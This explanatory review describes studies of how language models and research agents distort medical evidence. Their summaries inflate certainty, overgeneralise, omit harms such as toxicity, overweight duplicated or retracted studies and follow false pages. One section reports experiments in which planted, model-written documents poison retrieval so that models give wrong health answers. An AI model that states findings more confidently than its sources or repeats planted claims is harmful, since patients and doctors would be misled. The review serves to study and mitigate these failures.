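Abstracts also tend to make results look better than they are, which researchers call spin. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study that found spin in about 60% of abstracts from trials without a statistically significant result for the main outcome. It uses 30 such abstracts on cancer treatments, each paired with a version from which other researchers had removed the spin. One original abstract concludes that a treatment was "at least as effective" as its comparator, while the edited version concludes that it was not more effective. The hazard ratio, which compares how fast the disease progressed in the two groups, was 0.92, with an interval from 0.74 to 1.14.

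The researchers asked 22 models to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely each treatment was to benefit patients. Clinicians and cancer researchers in the earlier study had given ratings 0.71 points higher when the abstract contained spin. Every model's ratings differed by more than that, including those of models that could usually detect spin when asked about it. The models also wrote plain-language summaries of both versions of each abstract, and three of them then rated the treatments from the summaries alone. Ratings were 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the summary came from the abstract with spin, so the two sets of summaries must have differed. No people rated these summaries, and the models that did are easily swayed, so human readers might respond less strongly.

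When a summary repeats the spin in an abstract's conclusion, a reader needs the full article, or at least the results in the middle of the abstract, to see that the conclusion is too favourable. Comparing the summary with the conclusion alone would not expose the spin.

### Tables, figures and long pages

When a download returns the article itself, converting it to plain text usually preserves most of it. Zhang compared simple downloads with the same pages in a browser, for 3,307 pages where both had content. The median page kept 98.5% of its sentences and numerical facts, but 17.3% of pages lost more than a tenth. In a trial report, that tenth could contain the table of side effects. Text-only conversion also removes images, such as the flow diagram showing how many people dropped out of each group in a trial and why. Some reports give part of this information only in the diagram. Tables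 may keep their cells but lose their headings, as in the *Tessera* study.

A length limit, like the one in MS-Agent, cuts off the end of a long article, where authors usually discuss the trial's weaknesses. Even without a limit, summaries seem to follow the opening of a text slightly more closely than the rest. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) reports this for product reviews and news interviews. The average similarity between summary and source was 0.83 to 0.86 for the beginning and 0.82 to 0.84 for the end, depending on the model and the texts. The difference is small and may not carry over to medicine. If it does, summaries of journal articles would follow the abstract more closely than the rest, because it comes first, even when the model has the full text.

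### A trial abstract and a poor summary of it

The abstract of the drug X trial might read like this:

> Researchers randomly assigned 800 care-home residents over 75 to drug X or placebo for one year. On drug X, 120 of 400 residents (30%) fell, compared with 144 of 400 (36%) on placebo (risk ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.02). In an exploratory analysis of the 300 residents who had fallen in the year before the trial, 40% fell on drug X and 54% on placebo (risk ratio 0.74, 95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.95). Thirty-six residents (9%) fainted on drug X and 20 (5%) on placebo. A fifth of the residents left the trial early. Drug X may reduce falls in care-home residents, but larger trials are needed.

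A poor page summary might read like this:

> Drug X reduces the risk of falls in older adults by 26%. It is well tolerated and should be considered for fall prevention.

| | In the abstract | In the summary | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup | Risk 26% lower among residents with an earlier fall, 17% lower overall | "by 26%" | The subgroup's result stands for the whole trial |
| Absolute risk | 30% fell instead of 36% | Nothing | The reader cannot see that the difference is 6 in 100 |
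| Confidence interval | 0.68 to 1.02 | Nothing | The possibility of no effect disappears |
| Hedge | "may reduce" | "reduces" | Certainty inflation |
| Harms | 9% fainted instead of 5% | "well tolerated" | An omission and an unsupported claim |
| Population | Care-home residents over 75 | "older adults" | The finding covers people the trial did not include |
| Advice | Larger trials are needed | "should be considered" | A description becomes a recommendation |

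The only number in the summary is correct, but it applies only to residents who had fallen in the year before. The other 500 residents hardly benefited, with 24% falling on the drug and 25% on placebo. The difference in benefit between the two groups could easily be due to chance, which is why the abstract calls the analysis exploratory. For every 100 residents who took the drug for a year, about six fewer fell and four more fainted. The summary leaves out both of these figures, though a doctor who weighed them might well decide against the drug.

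### Overgeneralisation

Several of these changes make a finding broader than the source. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, counted three kinds:

- A result about the people studied becomes a general claim without a quantity, which linguists call a generic. "Residents on drug X fell less often" turns into "Drug X prevents falls".
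- The past tense becomes the present. "Reduced" described one trial, while "reduces" applies to patients now.
- A description becomes advice, as in "should be considered".

The study covered 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full articles. The 200 abstracts came from leading journals, and half were medical. A text counted as generalised if its results statement contained at least one of the three forms. The table shows the percentage of medical abstract summaries that were generalised, for five of the models and two different instructions. Of the abstracts themselves, 20% were generalised.

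| Model | Asked simply to summarise | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Most of the newer models did worse than the older ones. Claude was the exception, and none of its three versions differed significantly from the abstracts. Among the four older models, no more than 3% of summaries written with the simple instruction turned a description into advice. The most common change was restating a finding as a generic claim.

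In one example, a trial found that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, given once a week at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. The summary omitted the doses, the 26 weeks, the placebo and the lack of effect on body mass index. Nothing in the conclusion that Peters and Chin-Yee quote supported the word "safe".

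Some of the changes Peters and Chin-Yee counted are less serious. In one of their examples, a trial found that coffee "did not result in significantly more" extra heartbeats than avoiding caffeine, and ChatGPT-3.5 put the finding in the present tense, which would mislead few readers. Peters and Chin-Yee say that a generalisation can be justified, and they did not judge whether the evidence supported each one. Their figures show how often models widened a conclusion, but only some of those cases would mislead a doctor.

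Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries of 100 medical articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts write for doctors. The human summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalised. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the human writers, but the difference in frequency is smaller than that ratio suggests. If 20% of the human summaries had contained such a conclusion, about 55% of the models' summaries would have, which is less than three times as many. Press officers, who have reasons to exaggerate, might have done worse than the *Journal Watch* writers.

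Asking for accuracy made most models more likely to generalise conclusions, and nearly doubled the odds across all abstracts. However, the instruction, "do not introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing", was very general and did not mention populations, doses or tense. More specific instructions can help. In tests by Singha Roy and colleagues, telling models to match the strength and scope of each claim to the evidence, and giving them the full text of the cited pages, cut the share of overstated conclusions from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Claude Sonnet 5. Either measure alone reduced overstatement much less.

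Those tests also suggest that newer models still overgeneralise. On the same set of questions, 52% of Claude Opus 5.5's main conclusions were clearly stronger or broader than the cited sources supported, compared with 29% of Luna's. Some of the overstatement probably comes from merging several sources into one conclusion. The results suggest that Claude's good record in 2025 does not hold for every version and task.

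In a survey reported in *Generics in science communication* (2026), models rated scientific conclusions and generics higher than either laypeople or experts did. ChatGPT-5 preferred generics for reporting research, whereas the human respondents disliked them. Such a preference may be one reason models keep using generics in summaries.

### Certainty inflation

A summary can keep the population and the tense and still overstate how certain the source is. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *From 'May' to 'Is'* by asking five models to reword sentences without changing their meaning. One radiology report gave a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for an enlarged space behind the breastbone. Qwen3 8B reworded this to say that the disease was the cause.

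To measure such shifts, another model, GPT-5.4 mini, compared the original and the new version, labelled "Text A" and "Text B", and judged which expressed more certainty on a five-point scale. It compared each pair twice, once in each order. If the two judgements favoured different versions, the pair counted as a tie. The main figure is the share of pairs in which certainty rose or fell.

The researchers checked this measure against the judgements of 129 people, who together assessed 240 pairs. People agreed with one another only weakly (0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The model's judgements had a correlation of 0.47 with the average opinion, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual's. The model is a reasonable substitute for a group of readers, but any single judgement from it is weak evidence.

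| Task | Lowest share of changed sentences | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase a scientific finding | 37.5% (GPT-5.4 nano) | 64.0% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Rewrite it as a newspaper report | 44.3% (GPT-5.4 nano) | 75.3% (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) |
| Paraphrase a sentence from a radiology report | 24.3% (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) | 38.3% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Simplify that sentence for a patient | 12.5% (GPT-5.4 nano) | 26.8% (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) |

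Most models raised the certainty more often than they lowered it, typically 1.5 to 2 times as often. Llama lowered it more often than it raised it on the radiology sentences. By the same measure, journalists' news stories about the same findings changed the certainty in 23.9% of cases, roughly half the lowest rate for a model. This comparison is loose because the journalists were writing whole stories and may have known more about the findings than one sentence conveys. Larger models were not reliably better at preserving certainty. Claude's smallest version changed it in 29.1% of the radiology sentences, and its largest in 27.4%.

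All the medical sentences in these tests came from radiology reports, which describe what is visible in one patient. A trial's conclusion is a general claim about a treatment, so the higher rates for scientific findings may better indicate what happens to a claim like "drug X may reduce falls" when it is summarised.

The shifts can add up over several rewrites. Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times. For scientific findings, most of the change came with the first rewrite, but for radiology sentences it kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one rewrite and 40% after five, while the share with lowered certainty stayed almost flat. One possible reason is that the radiology sentences contained about three times as many words such as "possibly" and "suggests", which left more for later rewrites to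 remove. In a research agent, the wording of a finding can change four times, but the agent's parts do different jobs and often run on different models, so shifts could build up faster or more slowly than in this test.

The models preserved certainty better when they reworked whole documents than when they reworked single sentences. In full radiology reports, the certainty changed in 2% to 5% of the sentences that could be matched with the original. In academic abstracts, it changed in 15% to 25% of claims, and increases outnumbered decreases by at least three to one. The researchers treat these figures as preliminary because they did not check the method for whole documents against human readers. Part of the difference between whole documents and single sentences arises because half of the single radiology sentences were chosen for containing a hedge, while most sentences in a full report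 have none to drop.

Instructions reduced the problem but did not solve it. Belem and colleagues, who tested them only on the scientific findings, told the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing, and keep the original certainty. Together, the three instructions lowered the share of changed sentences from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news reports. The last instruction made increases and decreases in certainty roughly equal in number. That removes the bias on average, but a patient who reads one summary may still see a finding stated with more or less certainty than in the source.

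The evidence conflicts on the common advice to set a model's temperature (the randomness in its choice of words) to zero for factual work. At temperature zero, Peters and Chin-Yee found 76% lower odds of a generalised conclusion than at 0.7, while Belem and colleagues found more changes in certainty, mostly increases.

### Studies of medical summaries

Summaries of trials can be quite accurate on the points easiest to check. Zorcic and colleagues compared a language model's summaries of 96 trial abstracts with the originals. They first asked the model only to "summarize this abstract", then gave it a detailed prompt listing the items to include.

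| Item present and correct | Simple prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 44.8% | 85.4% |
| Trial phase | 54.5% | 97.1% |
| Blinding | 59.7% | 92.2% |
| Comparison groups | 75.8% | 94.7% |
| Main outcome | 84.4% | 92.7% |
| Patient population | 91.7% | 97.9% |

The low figures for the simple prompt probably reflect omissions more than false statements, since a missing item counted as inaccurate. They therefore show fairly well what a model leaves out when nobody specifies what to keep. Only four of the 96 summaries contained information not in the abstract. In a later check of 30 summaries from autumn 2025, the comparison group was wrong in two, the sample size in one and the main outcome in one. One person did each check, and the items checked did not include effect size, confidence interval or harms.

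Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, found a smaller share of unsupported facts in models' summaries than in people's, but the comparison overstates the models' advantage. Ten models summarised the abstracts of articles on prostate cancer, and a panel of five models split the summaries into single facts and checked each against the title and abstract. The panel found no support for 9.6% of the facts in the models' scientific summaries, compared with 40.6% of those in lay summaries written by people. The human summaries were about other articles, from a different collection, and explained the background for lay readers, which the models' scientific summaries did not. A person who had read the whole article could also include a correct detail from its results section, which the panel would count as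 unsupported if it was not in the abstract. Several of the researchers work for the drug company Pfizer.

In a stricter test, Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise the registry records of 200 completed trials for doctors, patients and insurers, with instructions to add nothing that was not in the record. One person scored 51 of the summaries from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). They averaged 2.73 for handling statistics, 2.29 for factual accuracy and 1.55 for avoiding unsupported claims. Because one person scored so few summaries, the ranking of the problems is more informative than the exact scores.

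Error rates also depend on whether researchers count sentences or whole summaries. Williams cites a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from clinical summaries and found made-up content in 1.47% of them. Of these errors, 44% were serious enough to affect a patient's care. If the errors occurred independently, about 14% of ten-sentence summaries would contain at least one.

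None of these figures measures how often a summary leaves out a harm. Rubinstein, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Summarizing clinical evidence utilizing large language models for cancer treatments*, come closest, although they gave the models no text to summarise. They asked four models to describe the evidence for six treatments of multiple myeloma and a related disease, and two haematologists rated the results. Claude 3.5 did best by a wide margin, and neither reviewer found invented content in its six texts, but they noted that it often played down or omitted evidence on toxicity. A model that summarised a trial report in this way would do well on a count of unsupported claims and still mislead a patient about the treatment. Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, argue that literature tools should report how much a summary has removed and whether the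 reader can still recover it.

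## Why can weak, outdated or false evidence get too much weight?

Even if every page summary is accurate, a system that combines them still has to weigh them against each other. In a systematic review, the reviewers do this with a formula and written judgements about each study. A language model that writes an answer from several documents has no separate weighting step. It processes all the documents in one prompt, and each document's influence depends on how it affects the model's choice of words. The model can produce an answer without counting patients, comparing study designs or checking whether five pages repeat one press release. A good model may do some of this unprompted, but a reader can't tell from the answer whether it did.

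### Five pages about two trials

A second invented drug, Y, is also meant to prevent falls. In a large trial, 600 of the 2,000 people taking Y fell, as did 600 of the 2,000 taking placebo. In a small trial, 15 of the 50 people taking Y fell, compared with 20 of the 50 taking placebo. The small trial's risk ratio is 0.75, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.44 to 1.29, so its result could easily be due to chance. A search finds one page about the large trial and four about the small one: the abstract, a press release and two news stories.

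A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies into one estimate. In its simplest form, each trial's weight is 1 divided by the variance of its result, which measures how far chance could have shifted it. For the logarithm of a risk ratio, the variance is

1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/b − 1/n₂

where a and b are the numbers of people who fell on the drug and on placebo, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. For the small trial this gives 1/15 − 1/50 + 1/20 − 1/50 = 0.077 and a weight of 13. For the large trial it gives 0.0023 and a weight of 429. The small trial therefore has 3% of the total weight. (A method that allows for real differences between trials would raise this to 5%.)

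| How the evidence counts | Weight of the small trial | Combined risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Each trial once, weighted by the formula | 3% | 0.99 |
| Each page as if it were a separate trial, weighted by the formula | 11% | 0.97 |
| Each page equally | 80% | 0.79 |

With the formula, drug Y makes practically no difference, even if someone mistakenly enters the small trial four times. If every page counts equally, the drug seems to prevent a fifth of all falls. Language models don't average pages like this, but they also have no formula that limits the small trial to its proper weight.

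Reviewers check for multiple reports of the same trial before pooling results, for example by comparing registration numbers. A model could do the same, but it often doesn't receive the details it would need. When Zorcic and colleagues asked a model simply to summarise trial abstracts, fewer than half of the summaries gave the correct sample size. A model that receives such summaries may be unable to tell that one trial had 40 times as many participants as another, or that four of five pages describe the same 100 people.

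### When most of the documents are wrong

*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) tested how documents of different quality change a model's answers to health questions. It used 49 questions from TREC, a long-running series of tests for search systems, with 22 about COVID-19 and 27 about other subjects, such as whether duct tape removes warts. Human assessors had already labelled web pages and news articles for each question as helpful (correct and credible) or harmful (contrary to the medical evidence).

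The researchers first gave each model one document at a time. The table shows the percentage of answers on the correct side when the 27 general questions were worded neutrally.

| Model | No document | One helpful document | One harmful document |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9 | 98.2 | 37.7 |
| GPT-5 | 81.6 | 98.7 | 43.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.4 | 97.4 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | 63.0 | 92.6 | 33.7 |
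| Phi-4 | 66.7 | 96.5 | 34.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.6 | 93.9 | 38.3 |

GPT-4.1 answered 24 of the 27 questions correctly from memory but got most of them wrong when given a single harmful page, so knowing the answer protected it only a little. A harmful document misled the models less often on COVID-19, where GPT-4.1 was still right 70.3% of the time and GPT-5 80.2%. The researchers suspect that developers trained their models more thoroughly against false claims about the pandemic than about everyday remedies.

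A search normally returns a mixture of helpful and misleading documents, so GPT-4.1 was also tested on sets of ten passages. When eight helpful passages came first, followed by two misleading ones, the model answered all the neutrally worded general questions correctly. When eight passages were of the most misleading kind and two were helpful, it was right only 4% of the time, even when the wording of the question favoured the correct answer.

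In these sets, the majority also came first, so number and position changed together. Position alone seems to matter less. When the model received one helpful document and one of the most misleading kind, it answered correctly 39.1% of the time with the helpful document first and 45.0% with it second. The proportion of wrong passages therefore probably explains most of the reversal. The experiment did not test copies of one page, but a model that follows eight passages out of ten would need to detect the duplication to avoid making the same mistake with eight copies.

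A question that assumes a false claim can also make a wrong answer more likely. The researchers wrote two versions of each question, one assuming the correct answer and one assuming the wrong answer, such as "My doctor told me that" followed by a false claim. Without any document, GPT-4.1 answered 92.5% of the general questions correctly when they assumed the correct answer and 66.7% when they assumed the wrong one. With a harmful document, the figures were 50.9% and 32.6%. With a helpful document, they were 97.4% and 93.0%, so the wording made much less difference.

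Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, labelled which side each answer took. Its labels mostly matched those of a second model, but no people checked them. The scores also don't cover doses, harms or certainty, so an answer on the correct side could still have got those wrong.

### One false page among true records

In the TREC experiment, the researchers gave the model its documents. *DRNOISE* (2026) tested agents that search for themselves, on 100 invented questions about business records rather than medicine. One question is which supplier held a valid safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and also delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No single record gives the answer, so the agent has to combine a list of suppliers, certificate expiry dates and shipment arrival times. The agent can also reach the same answer from a second set of records.

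The researchers ran every question twice, once with only the true records and once with a single false page added. For the question about suppliers, the false page was a short review in a trade publication that named the wrong company. Everything else stayed in the collection, including many unrelated documents. The figures are averages of three runs.

| Model | Correct without the false page | Correct with it | Previously correct answers replaced by the false one |
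|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

The agents failed even though the true records were within reach. GPT-5.4 found at least one of them in all 100 runs with the false page, but it searched less (4.5 times per question instead of 7.1) and collected all the records for one complete route in only 16 runs instead of 45. In most cases, it apparently stopped once it had something that looked like an answer. Stopping early does not explain every failure, because in two of three failed runs examined closely, the agent gave the false answer after its search had already returned a record that contradicted it.

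The effect also appeared with another agent and another search method. The score of MiroFlow, a different agent that also ran on GPT-5.4, fell from 70% to 22%. With a search that matched words instead of meaning, GPT-5.4 answered only 23 questions correctly before the false page was added, and it got all 23 wrong afterwards.

Medical searches differ from this test in two ways that should help. A trial report gives its main result directly, whereas the true answers in *DRNOISE* had to be pieced together from several records. A model also has some medical knowledge from its training, which can't have covered the invented suppliers. But some important facts about a treatment do have to be pieced together, such as whether four pages describe the same trial. A news story claiming that "drug Y prevents falls" lets the agent skip that work, as the trade review did.

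### How official a page looks

Models discount dubious sources to some extent. When the false claim in *DRNOISE* came from an anonymous forum post, GPT-5.4 adopted it in 54.3% of the cases it had previously got right, compared with 84.0% for the trade review. The forum post was also worded more hesitantly, which may explain part of the difference. An official audit report misled the model no more often than the trade review did (82.7%), so an ordinary, professional-looking page was evidently convincing enough.

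Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) describes a study in *The Lancet Digital Health* that tested 20 models. Mistakes in realistic hospital discharge notes misled the models more often than mistakes in social media conversations. It is usually sensible to trust a doctor's note over a social media post, but a page's style is a poor guide to how its information was obtained. A press release about a small trial can look as professional as a report on a large one.

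### Older studies and contradictory ones

Research on the same treatment can also conflict without any page being false, because knowledge changes or because studies differ in patients and methods. In *When Evidence Contradicts*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) examined how such conflicts affect models' answers about medicines. They asked five models, most of them small, six standard questions about each of 1,476 medicines, covering topics such as uses, doses and side effects. The models answered from abstracts published between 1975 and 2025, and the researchers used official Australian patient leaflets as the reference answers. For each question, the software chose five abstracts in one of three ways: those that best matched the question, those that contradicted the others most, or those that contradicted them least.

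The main score measured how many words an answer shared with the leaflet, from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.131 across the five models with the best-matching abstracts and 0.114 with the most contradictory ones. The paper reports an average loss of 18.2%, but the scores in its results table give a loss of 12% to 13%.

Contradiction may account for only a small part of even that loss. With the least contradictory abstracts, the score was 0.118, so about three-quarters of the loss occurred without strong contradictions. The more likely cause is that these abstracts fitted the question less well. The formula for choosing the best matches also favoured recent publications, so age may have played a part, but no test compared old abstracts with new ones. Shared words are also a crude measure, because "safe in pregnancy" and "not safe in pregnancy" have opposite meanings but share most of their words.

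The study suggests that favouring new papers would not remove the conflicts. A language model trained on biomedical text scored how strongly the abstracts contradicted one another, and the share with high scores rose over time. About half or more of the abstracts published since 2010 were in the top two of five bands for contradiction. An answer about a disputed treatment therefore has to explain the disagreement or choose between the studies, whatever their dates.

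### The same studies that the reviewers had

The clearest test of how models weigh evidence is to give them the studies from a systematic review and see whether they reach the reviewers' conclusion. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) did this with 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. For each question, a model could answer that an outcome was higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another, that the effect was uncertain, or that there was not enough data.

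Cochrane reviews list how much weight each study has in a pooled result. To make the task possible, the researchers included a question only if at least 75% of that weight came from studies whose available text included usable figures. The models did not have to search for or rank anything.

The best of the 24 models, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on only 62.4% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%. Larger models did better up to about 70 billion parameters, with little gain beyond that. Extra training on medical texts did not help and usually made a model worse.

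DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study on its own supported the review's conclusion, but only 41% of the time when none did. A review can reach a conclusion that none of its studies supports on its own by pooling their results. Suppose three trials each find a risk ratio of 0.80 with an interval from 0.61 to 1.06. None of them rules out that the treatment has no effect. Pooled, they give the same risk ratio with an interval from 0.68 to 0.94, which does. Reviewers can also decide that the evidence doesn't support a benefit even though several studies report one, because they judge those studies too small or too badly run.

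The comparison has a weakness because DeepSeek V3 itself classified whether each study supported the conclusion. If it misread a study, that study counted as disagreeing, and the model would probably misread it again in the main test. Some of the gap between 92% and 41% may therefore come from errors in reading individual studies rather than in weighing them against one another.

On average, the models did worst when the reviewers had called an effect uncertain, and tended to choose a firmer answer instead. They also agreed with the reviewers less often when the certainty of the evidence was low. Even when a second prompt included instructions to describe each study's design and participants and to grade the evidence, the models did worse when fewer studies supported the review's conclusion. Certainty inflation can therefore occur even if every page summary keeps its "may", because the model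 that combines the summaries can still treat weak studies as strong.

The reviewers had an advantage because the models had the full text of only 114 of the 329 studies, and abstracts often contain too little detail to show whether a trial was well run. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But an agent that works from page summaries usually has even less information about each study than these models did.

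### Retracted papers

A journal can retract an article, usually because of serious errors or misconduct. A retracted trial should normally have no weight in an answer about a treatment, but a system can only leave the trial out if it has information about the retraction.

Models rarely identify retracted articles from their training alone. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles that had attracted a lot of public attention. All had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended, but the models still described 82% to 88% of them as not retracted. Their answers often cited the lack of any sign of a retraction in the text, which suggests that they were based only on that text. In a comparison with more than 34,000 valid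 articles, only about one answer in a thousand wrongly claimed a retraction.

Tools with web access can check whether an article has been retracted, but many have failed to do so. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026) tested the free versions of nine tools in mid-2025 on 15 retracted articles, 13 of them medical. The researchers asked each tool for an overview of the subject, relevant articles and a summary of the retracted article, then whether it had been retracted and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight of the 15 articles. Three tools built for research (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) did not do so for any article. The scoring was strict, since a tool that called an article "heavily criticized" without mentioning the retraction got no credit.

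The first two questions are the most realistic for a patient or doctor asking about a treatment. In response, Microsoft Copilot presented the retracted article without a warning in two of 15 cases, ChatGPT in three and SciSpace in eight. The researchers assessed OpenEvidence, the service for clinicians, separately because it covered only some of the articles. It did well in the overviews but poorly when asked directly about retractions.

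Two other tests from 2025 found similar problems. *MIT Technology Review* put questions based on 21 retracted papers to four research tools. According to the article's text in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, Elicit cited five of the papers without a warning, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18. Consensus has since started to use retraction data. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) took a conclusion about stem cells from each of 93 retracted papers and asked three models which study had reached it. ChatGPT-4o drew on retracted papers in 74 answers and mentioned the retraction in about 46 of them. Grok 3 drew on them in 69 and mentioned it in 32. The questions pointed to the retracted papers, so the models were not wrong to find them, but they should have mentioned every retraction. DeepSeek drew on only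 one, mainly because it made up references in 82 of its answers.

A retraction can also get lost in a summary. *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation*, from the library of the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer centre, describes a case in which Elicit linked to a copy of an article with a retraction stamp on every page. The library warns that people who read only AI-generated summaries or tables of study results may never see the stamp. If one model condenses the page and another writes the answer, the stamp may not reach the second model either.

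### Pages written to influence the answer

People who want to mislead a search system, for example to sell a product or spread a belief, can design pages to rank highly for a certain question or to make a model more likely to repeat a claim. These pages don't have to look suspicious. The false documents in *DRNOISE* looked like ordinary business reports and contained no instructions to the model.

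Amirshahi and colleagues' health experiment included planted documents that a language model had written in an earlier study. The most effective kind reduced accuracy far more than misleading pages written by people. With one planted document of this kind, GPT-4.1 answered 4.4% of the general questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 2.6%, compared with 37.7% and 43.4% with a misleading page written by a person.

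Planted documents can also push better ones out of the results. When a ranking program chose the top ten passages from the whole collection, about 94% of those for the general questions came from planted documents, and GPT-4.1 got only 13.0% of the answers right. Planted documents made up about 77% of the collection, which is extreme. Their share on the real web should be much lower for most questions, although it might be high for an obscure remedy that few others have written about. Still, the result shows that ranking by relevance can make the problem worse, because planted pages can match a question more closely than genuine ones.

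### What reduces the problem

Much of the damage in *DRNOISE* was reversible. The researchers tried several remedies on GPT-5.4. In this series of tests, the model had answered 81 of the 100 questions correctly before they added the false page.

| What the model received | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Search, with the false page in the collection | 12 |
| The same, with a general instruction to verify what it found | 28 |
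| The same, with an instruction to distinguish summaries from the underlying records | 64 to 67 |
| Search, with a page that stated the true answer in place of one set of records | 63 |
| All the true records at once, without a search, and the false page | 91 |

The detailed instructions recovered more than three-quarters of the loss. Both versions were written by people who knew what the trap was, so the instructions may work less well against other kinds of misleading pages. For medical searches, a similar instruction might be to trace every news story back to the trial report. The last row shows that the model could usually identify which answer the records supported once it had them all, so its main weakness was that it stopped searching too early.

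The result for a page with the true answer is encouraging for medicine, where a systematic review often states the conclusion directly. But with both pages in the collection, the model still gave the false answer to 29 of the 81 questions it had previously answered correctly.

Another approach, which goes further than ranking documents by level of evidence, is to appraise the evidence in a separate step. *DeepER-Med* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, developed at the US National Institutes of Health. The system splits a question into smaller ones and searches medical databases for each. It then screens the results for relevance, strength of evidence and quality of methods, using criteria that users can inspect. The references come straight from the databases, so the model cannot invent them.

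Eleven experts compared its answers to 100 research questions with those of OpenAI Deep Research, OpenEvidence and Google's AI Mode, without knowing which system had written which. They rated 77 of its answers as highly accurate, against 69 for the best of the other three, and its references as highly relevant in 81 cases, against 59. But the experts had written the questions, and some of them co-wrote the paper. More than half of the questions were about the biology of diseases rather than treatment. The systems also differed in their models and databases, so the comparison does not show how much of the advantage came from the appraisal step.

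In a smaller test with eight real cancer cases, three clinicians judged that the system's conclusions agreed with those of a hospital's specialist panel in seven cases, but that its evidence was complete in only five. The experts who rated the research questions found that some answers listed relevant studies without connecting them, and that in others, older studies with many citations got more weight than newer findings.

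## At which step do the errors enter?

A reader who finds a false sentence in a finished answer can't tell whether the page summary, the notes or the final writing introduced it. Hirsch and colleagues developed a method for finding the step that introduced the error. They applied it to the three open-source agents that ranked highest in May 2026 on DeepResearch Bench, a set of research questions from 22 fields.

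One of the three agents, MS-Agent, passes text from a searcher to a researcher, a reporter and an orchestrator. Nvidia's AI-Q has no reporter. Its orchestrator runs on GPT-5.2 and writes the report from the notes of researchers that run on a much smaller model. Its searcher is Tavily, a commercial search service that returns extracts from the top three pages for each query, along with a short answer based on all three. The third agent, TrajectoryKit, runs every part on one small model, gpt-oss-20b.

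### Testing each part against its own input

Developers usually measure citation recall, the share of statements needing a citation that are supported by their cited sources. This shows how many statements in a report fail, but not which step introduced the errors. Hirsch and colleagues also tested each part of the system against its own input. If the searcher makes an error in a page summary and the researcher repeats it, only the searcher fails this test.

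The test checks one sentence at a time, using a language model, GPT-5 mini, to make the judgements. The model first copies out every passage in the input that supports the sentence, and the software confirms that those passages occur there. If they support the sentence, the software sets aside any passage without a source, and the model judges whether the rest still support it. Finally, the model judges whether the sentence's own citations cover the passages it needs.

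A sentence can fail in four ways. Suppose a note on drug X gives the share of residents who fell and links to the trial report. It also gives the price, €40 a month, and links to a pharmacy. It adds, without a link, that people usually take the drug at night.

| Error | What is wrong | What the orchestrator might write |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The input does not support the sentence, or supports only part of it | "Drug X prevents hip fractures" |
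| Reliance on uncited input | The input supports the sentence but names no source | "People usually take drug X at night" |
| Uncited output | The input names a source, but the sentence drops it | "30% fell on drug X and 36% on placebo", with no link |
| Insufficient citations | The sentence cites some of the sources it needs | "For €40 a month, 30% fall instead of 36%", with a link to the trial only |

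A hallucination in this sense is an unsupported claim. The other errors are in the citations, so the statement itself may be correct. A hallucination can also be true. In one example, the orchestrator added points about Japanese food buyers that were not in its input, but the study it cited did discuss some of them.

To trace an error, the method starts with a sentence in the final report that the cited pages do not support. It tests the orchestrator first and stops if the orchestrator fails. Otherwise, it follows the supporting passage back to the part that wrote it and repeats the test, until a part fails or it reaches an original page.

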